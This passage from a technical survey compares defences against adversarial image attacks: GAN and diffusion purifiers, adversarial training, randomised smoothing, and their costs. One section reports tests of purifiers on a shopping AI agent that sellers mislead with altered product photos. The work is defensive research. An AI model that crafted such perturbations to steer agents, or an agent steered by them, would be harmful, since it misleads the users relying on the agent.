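The accuracy figures are much less convincing. The AutoAttack row lists DiffPure at 73.0%, but Nie and colleagues measured only 40.9% with the same budget and kind of classifier when AutoAttack used gradients through the purifier. The 73.0% and the figures next to it therefore probably come from attacks on the classifier alone.

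Diff-PGD sends its gradients through a diffusion model, so it is the strongest attack either paper used. Even so, it left DiffPure at 53.8%, while exact gradients brought it down to 22% at half the budget. OSCP's developers also argue that averaging over random runs is unnecessary because their one-step model is deterministic. But their purifier mixes random noise into each image before that step, and they fixed the random seed in every experiment. If a deployed system draws new noise for each image, a proper test has to average over it.

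A one-step purifier should be much easier to test than DiffPure, since an attacker can backpropagate through it directly. A full attack with hundreds of steps would be feasible, and until someone runs one, 59.0% and 63.0% should be treated as upper limits. One-step purification may also make it practical to train a diffusion purifier on classification loss. AToP's version of this training took about 140 times as long with a diffusion model as with a GAN.

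LightPure (2024) returns to using a GAN, which purifies an image in one pass on a Jetson Nano, a small computer board for devices such as robots. This brings back the GAN training stage, but the purifier works on hardware that could never run DiffPure at a useful speed. As with APE-GAN, the accuracy of such a purifier should be measured under an attack on the generator and classifier together.

PureVQ-GAN (2025) is another one-pass GAN purifier, but it cleans poisoned training data, meaning images that an attacker has altered so that a classifier trained on them learns the wrong thing. The cleaning happens before training, so it adds no delay when the classifier is in use. Results against poisoning don't show how well a purifier would handle adversarial examples at test time.

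### Full-resolution inputs to AI agents

Most tests of purifiers use small pictures with one object in the middle. An AI agent that shops online has to read a whole page, and a seller could upload an altered product photo to make the agent choose that product. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, published in November 2026, tests diffusion purifiers in this setting with an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text.

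In one task, the agent sees a shop page of 960 by 540 pixels with five products and must pick the one it was told to find. The attacker changes the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255 per colour value, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. Some attacks are designed to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply. In the other task, the agent answers questions about text in photographs.

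The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest. Its official version shrinks the input to 256 by 256 pixels, which makes small text unreadable. A four-step version that also shrank the input lowered accuracy on clean text questions by 35.7 points. Running it on overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the loss to 10.8 points, based on the average score of four purified copies. A majority vote over 20 copies reduced it to 4.0 points. At 1.41 seconds each, 20 copies take about 28 seconds per photograph if they run one after another.

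On clean shop pages, the tiled version lowered the score by only 3.0 points. It took 1.05 seconds per copy on an H100, a fast data-centre graphics card, compared with 45.57 seconds for the original 200 steps. The 200-step version was no better on clean pages and barely better under attack.

The attention-based noise didn't help either. Removing it made no clear difference, and a plain diffusion purifier with one noise level for the whole page did about as well. SSNI, which estimates how much noise each image needs, did worse because smooth, visible changes looked to its estimator like normal content. The results for fixed noise levels show the trade-off clearly:

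| Noise level | Points lost on clean pages | Robust accuracy, purifier unknown to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

The attacked set had only 60 pages, so the fall from 88.3% to 81.7% is a difference of four pages. The loss on clean pages is a stronger reason to stop at 0.2 or 0.3.

The comparison also included cheap defences, such as compressing the page as a JPEG or adding random noise without removing it. An attacker who knows the defence can optimise the attack through it:

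| Defence | Attacker doesn't know it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same, with more background noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion with a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The diffusion purifiers clearly do better than the low-compute defences, even against an attacker who knows about them. But their figures in the last column are upper limits, because the attack ran for only 60 steps and averaged over only two draws of noise per step. On 20 of the pages, running it for 180 steps and adding a restart lowered the fixed-level purifier's score from 95.0% to 80.0%, and Divide-and-Conquer's from 97.5% to 95.0%. The version with more background noise loses 5.3 points on clean pages and wasn't tested against this longer attack.

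### GAN, diffusion and one-pass purifiers compared

The robust accuracies below come from different datasets, perturbation budgets and attacks, so we can't use them to rank the purifiers. The one-step diffusion purifiers have the highest robust accuracies on ImageNet mainly because nobody has tested them as rigorously as DiffPure has been tested.

| Purifier | Training cost | Time per image | Robust accuracy in the hardest test described | Ease of evaluation |
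|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN, with search | A GAN; 197 minutes for CIFAR-10 | 0.675 seconds for a small grey image | 3% on MNIST, with a generous $\ell_2$ limit | Hard; needs an attack on the generator's own images |
| APE-GAN, one pass | A GAN, trained on attacked images | One network pass | 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with no fixed budget | Easy; ordinary gradients work |
| AToP, one pass | Fine-tuning of a pretrained GAN, with labels and attacks | One network pass | 72.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack; probably too high | Moderate; needs averaging over random damage |
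| DiffPure, many steps | None if a suitable model exists | 11 to 53 seconds for an ImageNet photograph | 41.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255; 22% on ImageNet at 4/255 | Very hard; exact gradients can take days |
| OSCP, one step | Short distillation, with labels and attacks | 0.1 to 0.8 seconds | 59.0% on ImageNet at 8/255, after ten attack steps | Fairly easy, but still lacks a long attack |
| *DBLP*, one step | Short distillation, with labels and attacks | 0.2 seconds | 63.0% on ImageNet at 8/255, after ten attack steps | Fairly easy, but still lacks a long attack |

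## Defences that need no separate purifier

A defender who can retrain the classifier may not need a purifier. Adversarial training has the best results of any well-tested defence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the trained classifier runs at normal speed. Other methods use a GAN only during training, train one network to both classify and denoise, or classify many noisy copies of an image and choose the most common label.

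### How adversarial training works

Mądry and colleagues' objective has an attack nested inside the training. In practice, each round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and shift each one to a random point $x'$ within the perturbation budget.
2. Attack the current classifier with $K$ steps of PGD. Each step is $x' \leftarrow \Pi\big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(f_\theta(x'), y))\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the budget.
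3. Update the classifier to lower its loss on the attacked images: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x'), y)$.
4. Start again with new images and new attacks, since the old attacks may no longer fool the updated classifier.

Ordinary training runs the network forward and backward once per batch. Adversarial training also runs a $K$-step attack, which adds $K$ more such passes, so it takes about $K+1$ times as much computation, or 11 times with a ten-step attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times.

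They reduced the computation by doing most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finishing with a short stage on full-size images with a three-step attack. Halving the width and height of the images cut the computation by three quarters. On ImageNet, this lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage cut the computation by a further half, as expected from the formula (two passes instead of four), and robust accuracy stayed at 52.5%.

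All of this work happens before the classifier is deployed. At test time the system computes $f(x)$ in one pass, with no search and no second network. A buyer can usually run AutoAttack on it directly, because its gradients are usable.

### Current results

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. These are some of its CIFAR-10 entries at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In a name such as WideResNet-94-16, the first number is the depth and the second is the width relative to a basic design.

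| Network | Year | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2024 | 20 million synthetic | 92.2% | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

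The adversarially trained network in the last row has the best current result. Its accuracy is about 32 points higher than DiffPure's, which was 41.8% at the same budget when the attacker had exact gradients. However, the network is also much larger than DiffPure's classifier.

Much of the progress since 2020 seems to come from synthetic training images. Between 2020 and 2023, the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture gained 13.6 points of robust accuracy and 8 points of clean accuracy. The 2023 version was trained with 50 million images from a diffusion model, though other parts of the training also changed. A generative model can therefore be very useful to a defender without running at test time.

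Network size matters less, since the leading model has about ten times as many parameters as WideResNet-28-10 and was trained on 15 times as many synthetic images, but scores only six points higher. Results are much lower without extra data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares methods on WideResNet-34-10, including one from 2026 that reached 86.4% clean accuracy and 48.1% under AutoAttack.

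The second-placed network on the leaderboard changes the activations of an adversarially trained classifier after training. It scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack that used BPDA lowered its score to 73.1%. An unusual design therefore needs to be tested with an attack made for it, even if it has no purifier.

On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the best model listed in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) is a Swin-L, a vision transformer with about 200 million parameters. It reaches 78.6% clean accuracy and 59.7% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion web images. DiffPure's 22% at this budget was measured on only 100 images, with a smaller classifier, but differences in size are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

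### The cost in clean accuracy

A made-up example shows why a robust classifier may do worse on unaltered images. Suppose a classifier has to tell two kinds of image apart. One large feature, worth +1 or −1, matches the label in 90% of images. Each of 3,000 pixels is also shifted towards the correct label by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The shifts add up to about 60, and the sum typically varies by only $0.25\sqrt{3000} \approx 14$, so a classifier that adds up the pixels is almost always right.

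An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.03 moves the sum by 90, which leaves it about 30 in the wrong direction and makes the classifier nearly always wrong. The same shift barely affects the large feature. With ordinary training, the classifier relies mainly on the pixels and gets almost 100% on clean images but about 1% under attack. With adversarial training, it relies mainly on the large feature and gets 90% with or without the attack.

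*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 robust models from RobustBench. They lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, the average loss was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact architecture matches.

The best models lose less accuracy, but how much less depends on which ordinary classifier they are compared with. The CIFAR-10 leader is only 1.1 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists as a baseline (94.8%), but 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier that Bunzel found (99.5%). For an owner, the relevant comparison is with the classifier they would otherwise use.

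Another way to recover clean accuracy is to combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, sixth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, does this and reaches 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. It runs two networks on every image, which is still far quicker than searching through a GAN.

### Attacks unlike those in training

Adversarial training prepares the classifier for one kind of change, usually small shifts in every pixel's value. Other changes can still cause many errors. In the AToP tests, an attack that bends images slightly fooled an adversarially trained classifier almost every time, but the fine-tuned GAN purifier did much better.

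Adversarially trained classifiers can do worse than ordinary ones on images altered by something other than an attack. Croce and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial fog, an ordinary classifier scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, and the adversarially trained classifiers may have learned to ignore the faint patterns that remain visible.

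Fog is an especially bad case for adversarial training, however. Across many kinds of corruption, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 82.8%, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary one, although the robust network was also larger and had extra data. On ImageNet, a robust WideResNet-50-2 scored 36.1%, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training can help or harm, so the owner has to test the network on the changes likely to occur in practice.

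Training larger models on more data appears to help against attacks that use a different norm from the one used in training. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and it beat the best earlier model trained that way by about 14 points under $\ell_2$ attacks and 13 under $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the total of all the changes.

### Retraining for each model and task

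A robust CIFAR-10 classifier can't protect another company's classifier, and a new set of classes needs new adversarial training. One possible remedy is to make a general-purpose model robust and build many applications on it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Double Visual Defense* with CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions and can therefore classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on.

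Earlier work briefly fine-tuned CLIP on attacked ImageNet images. One resulting model had 42.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation size of 4/255, compared with 0% for the original CLIP. But its clean accuracy on ObjectNet, another collection of object photographs, fell from 68.9% to 39.6%.

Wang and colleagues instead used adversarial training from the start, on a web dataset of about a billion images. Their model's accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack. On ObjectNet, it was 63.3% and 42.9%. The model is also larger than the fine-tuned ones, so the training method doesn't account for all of its accuracy. They note that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more computation to a process that already requires a lot of it.

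One organisation could adversarially train a model once and let others build on it, which weakens the objection that every task needs its own adversarial training. This doesn't help someone whose supplier has already built a classifier on an ordinary model.

### GANs that work only during training

GanDef and Rob-GAN both add a GAN to adversarial training and remove it afterwards. They avoid the purifier's delay and the mismatch between real images and reconstructions, but they still have some of the difficulty of training two networks against each other.

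Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, treat the classifier as the generator. A discriminator $D$ reads the classifier's raw class scores $z$ and guesses whether the image was clean or attacked. The classifier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x), y)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(D(z), s)\big],$$

where $s$ records whether the image was attacked and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. The classifier is rewarded for correct labels and for scores that hide the attack from the discriminator. If it succeeds completely, an attack leaves no trace in the scores and can't change the label.

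In the first version, accuracy on MNIST fluctuated widely during training. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the second term putting too much pressure on the classifier, so they applied that term only to attacked images. This made training much steadier.

On CIFAR-10, GanDef reached 84.1% accuracy on clean images and 45.6% under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training on the same mixture of clean and attacked images, without the discriminator, gave 83.7% and 43.5%, so the discriminator seems to have added about two points under attack. Training on attacked images alone, also without the discriminator, gave higher accuracy under the same attack (48.3%) but lower clean accuracy (82.1%).

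The GanDef-Comb variant keeps the discriminator at test time as a detector. Accuracy under the 20-step attack rose to 73.6%, while clean accuracy fell to 64.0%. The paper describes no attack designed to fool both the discriminator and the classifier, so the 73.6% is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows about the detector.

*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh) uses the generator in a more familiar way, to produce labelled images, while an attacker alters the real ones with PGD. The discriminator has two outputs: one tells real images from generated ones, and the other predicts the class. After joint training, a further stage trains only the class output, on attacked versions of both real and generated images. The defender then discards the generator and uses the class output as the classifier.

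Adversarial training can make a classifier robust around its training images but leave it easy to fool around new ones. Rob-GAN addresses this weakness with a generator, which can produce any number of extra images that fall between the training images. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget equivalent to about 5/255, Rob-GAN's accuracy under PGD attack was 57.4%, compared with 53.7% for adversarial training with the same network. At twice the budget, the figures were 30.3% and 23.6%. Clean accuracy was nearly the same (81.1% and 81.5%).

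A generator trained with the loss function of an earlier GAN of this type can ignore its random input and produce the same pictures whenever it is given a particular label, a form of mode collapse. Liu and Hsieh changed the loss so that the discriminator's class output learned only from real images. Attacking the real images shown to the discriminator also sped up GAN training. But their largest tests used only 143 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the robust classifier labelled only 32.4% of clean images correctly.

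A third design, *AutoGAN* (Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov, 2018), keeps its generator, an autoencoder that processes each test image before the discriminator classifies it. The autoencoder is therefore a purifier trained jointly with the classifier. The discriminator has two labels for each class, one for real images and one for generated ones, and adds their probabilities to get the final answer.

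The paper's best result is 89% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 1% for an ordinary classifier. The only task was telling threes from sevens, where guessing gets 50%, and the attacks targeted the discriminator but not the autoencoder. A white-box attacker can attack both networks together, as Carlini and Wagner did with APE-GAN, although Lindqvist and colleagues argue that attackers can reach only the discriminator.

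In another test, an ordinary classifier trained on the autoencoder's output replaced the discriminator. It scored 50% at the two smaller budgets and 1% and 3% at the larger ones. The autoencoder therefore doesn't work as an add-on, and changing the classifier means retraining both networks.

None of these three papers reports a test as strong as AutoAttack, and none of the designs appears on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The leading networks still use Rob-GAN's central idea of training on generated images, but their developers make the images with a generative model that is already trained, so they don't have to keep a generator and a discriminator in balance while training the classifier.

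### Networks that classify and denoise

The combined network of Thiry and Guth estimates $\log p(y, c)$, the joint log-probability of a noisy image $y$ and a class $c$. (Here $y$ is an image, not a label.) A standard formula turns the network's gradient into a denoised image:

$$\hat{x} = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla_y \log p(y),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Training adds the classification loss to the squared error of the denoised image.

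The connection with robustness comes from the gradient that an attacker would use. It equals

$$\nabla_y \log p(c \mid y) = \frac{D_c(y) - D(y)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $D(y)$ is the denoised image and $D_c(y)$ is the denoised image when the network also knows the class. Suppose the two versions differ by 0.01 at one pixel. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the gradient there is 1. With $\sigma = 0.01$ it is 100, so a tiny change to the pixel could have a large effect on the classification. A good denoiser hardly needs the class to clean up an image with so little noise, so the two versions should nearly agree. Training the network to denoise well therefore also discourages large gradients.

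This design needs no attacked images and no GAN, and classification still takes a single pass. Thiry and Guth report competitive classification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compare its robustness with a standard classifier's, which is a weak baseline because a standard CIFAR-10 classifier scores 0% at 8/255. The owner also has to train a new classifier with an architecture that suits both tasks.

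### Randomised smoothing

All the robust accuracies so far are upper limits that a better attack could lower. Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that Salman and colleagues used with their denoiser, gives a lower limit. It returns the label that the classifier gives most often under Gaussian noise:

$$h(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

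If the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above 1/2, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The noise makes this proof possible. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. In the worst case, the winning label's probability falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. That probability reaches 1/2 when $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the radius.

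Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and the classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". The true probability could be a little below 99%, but with 99.9% confidence it is at least 98.6%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.986) \approx 2.20$,

$$R = 0.25 \times 2.20 = 0.55 .$$

With that confidence, the smoothed classifier still returns "cat" after any change with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.55. For a CIFAR-10 image, this covers an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by up to $0.55/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0099$, or about 2.5/255. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 is more than three times as large.

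The radius grows only slowly with the number of copies. If all 10,000 had been labelled "cat", it would be 0.80, and with 100 copies it could be at most 0.375. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. More copies also take longer, so a server that can classify 1,000 images per second needs ten seconds for the 10,000 copies of one image.

The guarantee holds for every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented. It holds even if the attacker knows the whole system except the noise, which the system draws after the attack. Croce and colleagues therefore exempt smoothing from their criticism that random defences often only make gradient attacks harder. But a guaranteed label can still be wrong, so certified accuracy is the useful measure.

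Guarantees against $\ell_\infty$ attacks are also possible, but they greatly reduce accuracy. One 2020 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of only 44.7%.

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on very noisy images, so smoothing usually requires training the classifier on such images. Denoised smoothing, developed by Salman and colleagues, instead puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. This brings back a separate network and training stage, along with some of the same mismatch, especially if the denoiser is trained without access to the classifier.

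Unlike the purifiers that adaptive attacks broke, this combination has a guarantee that holds for any denoiser. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as a single function $f$ and depends only on the noise and the vote. A bad denoiser makes the votes less consistent, which shrinks the radius, but a correctly calculated radius still holds, apart from the small statistical risk.

### Comparing the options

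The figures in this table come from different tests, so they show each approach's rough strengths rather than an exact ranking. "Known attacks" are the kind each defence was designed or trained for.

| | Separate GAN purifier | Adversarial training | GAN in training only | Classifier-denoiser | Randomised smoothing | Denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | One GAN for each kind of image | 3 to 30 times ordinary training | Adversarial training plus a GAN | One network with two losses | Training on noisy images | One denoiser |
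| Time per image | 0.675 seconds with Defense-GAN; one extra pass with APE-GAN | One pass | One pass | One pass | Hundreds or thousands of passes | The same, plus denoising each copy |
| Clean accuracy | Small loss on digits, often large on harder images | Average loss of about 8 points; best models lose less | 81% to 84% on CIFAR-10 | Competitive with ordinary classifiers | Falls as noise increases | Falls as noise increases |
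| Known attacks | Good if the attacker ignores the purifier; usually poor otherwise | 73.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | No better than 46% at 8/255 for GanDef | Better than an ordinary classifier | 45% certified on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 | 20% to 41% certified in the same test |
| Unseen attacks | Needs no attack in training, but an adaptive attack can break it | Sometimes very poor | Probably similar to adversarial training | Needs no attack in training | Covered within the radius only | Covered within the radius only |
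| Guarantee | None | None | None | None | Yes, in $\ell_2$ | Yes, in $\ell_2$ |
| Reuse across classifiers | Yes, for the same kind of image | No, unless they share a robust base model | No | No | No, each needs noise training | Yes |

### One classifier under the owner's control

Suppose a company owns a classifier and its labelled training data, and ordinary training takes ten hours on one graphics card. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about 110 hours, which is 100 hours more. Defense-GAN's search would use up those 100 hours after

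$$\frac{100 \times 3{,}600}{0.675} \approx 533{,}000 \text{ images},$$

even if training the GAN cost nothing. A service with a million images a day would pass that number on the first day. One with 1,000 images a day would take almost a year and a half, so for a small service the computing cost alone doesn't settle the choice.

The loss of clean accuracy may matter more. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are adversarial and always fool the ordinary classifier. The average robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey loses 7.6 points of clean accuracy and has a robust accuracy of 53.4%, so it would mislabel about 750 more clean images and get about 53 more attacked images right. Adversarial training is then worthwhile only if an error on an attacked image is at least 14 times as harmful as an ordinary error. The current leader, compared with RobustBench's ordinary network, would mislabel 109 more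 clean images and get 74 more attacked images right, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5.

A ratio of 14 may be easy to justify for a classifier that approves payments or checks identity documents, but probably not for one that sorts holiday photographs, where the sensible choice may be to use no defence.

If the company does want a defence, it should start with adversarial training, and can save work by adapting one of the robust models that Croce and colleagues offer for download. Smoothing is the better choice if the company needs a guarantee and can accept the time the votes take. A purifier is worth adding in front of the robust classifier only if an adaptive test of the pair shows an improvement over the classifier alone. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested four purifiers with robust classifiers, and none improved them.

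### Several classifiers that their user cannot retrain

Suppose a company sends each customer photograph to five outside recognition services. It can't see the services' parameters or change their training, which rules out adversarial training, GanDef, Rob-GAN and a combined classifier-denoiser. It can only change the image before sending it, or combine their answers.

A purifier has a clear advantage here, because the company can train it without labels or access to the services and send one cleaned image to all five. At Defense-GAN's speed, cleaning the image once adds 0.135 seconds per answer instead of 0.675. The company can keep the purifier if it replaces one of the services, and can switch the purifier off if it causes too many errors on clean images.

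Denoised smoothing is also possible, but every noisy copy is a separate request. Suppose each service charges $1 for 1,000 requests:

| Method | Requests per photograph | Cost per photograph | Largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purify once | 5 | $0.005 | No guarantee |
| 100 noisy copies | 500 | $0.50 | 0.375 |
| 10,000 noisy copies | 50,000 | $50 | 0.80 |

The company could purify every photograph and use smoothing only for the few where a wrong label would be very expensive. It would have to accept a low certified accuracy because it can't train the denoiser on the services' gradients. A denoiser trained on similar classifiers may do almost as well as one trained on those gradients, though, as Salman and colleagues found on ImageNet.

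If the photographs show everyday objects, the company can use a ready-made diffusion model as the purifier instead of a GAN and skip the training stage. A one-step version is fast enough for most uses. Whichever purifier the company chooses, it has to test it with each service separately, because one classifier may mislabel a cleaned image that another labels correctly. An attacker can train a similar purifier and attack it together with public classifiers, so the tests should include such attacks.
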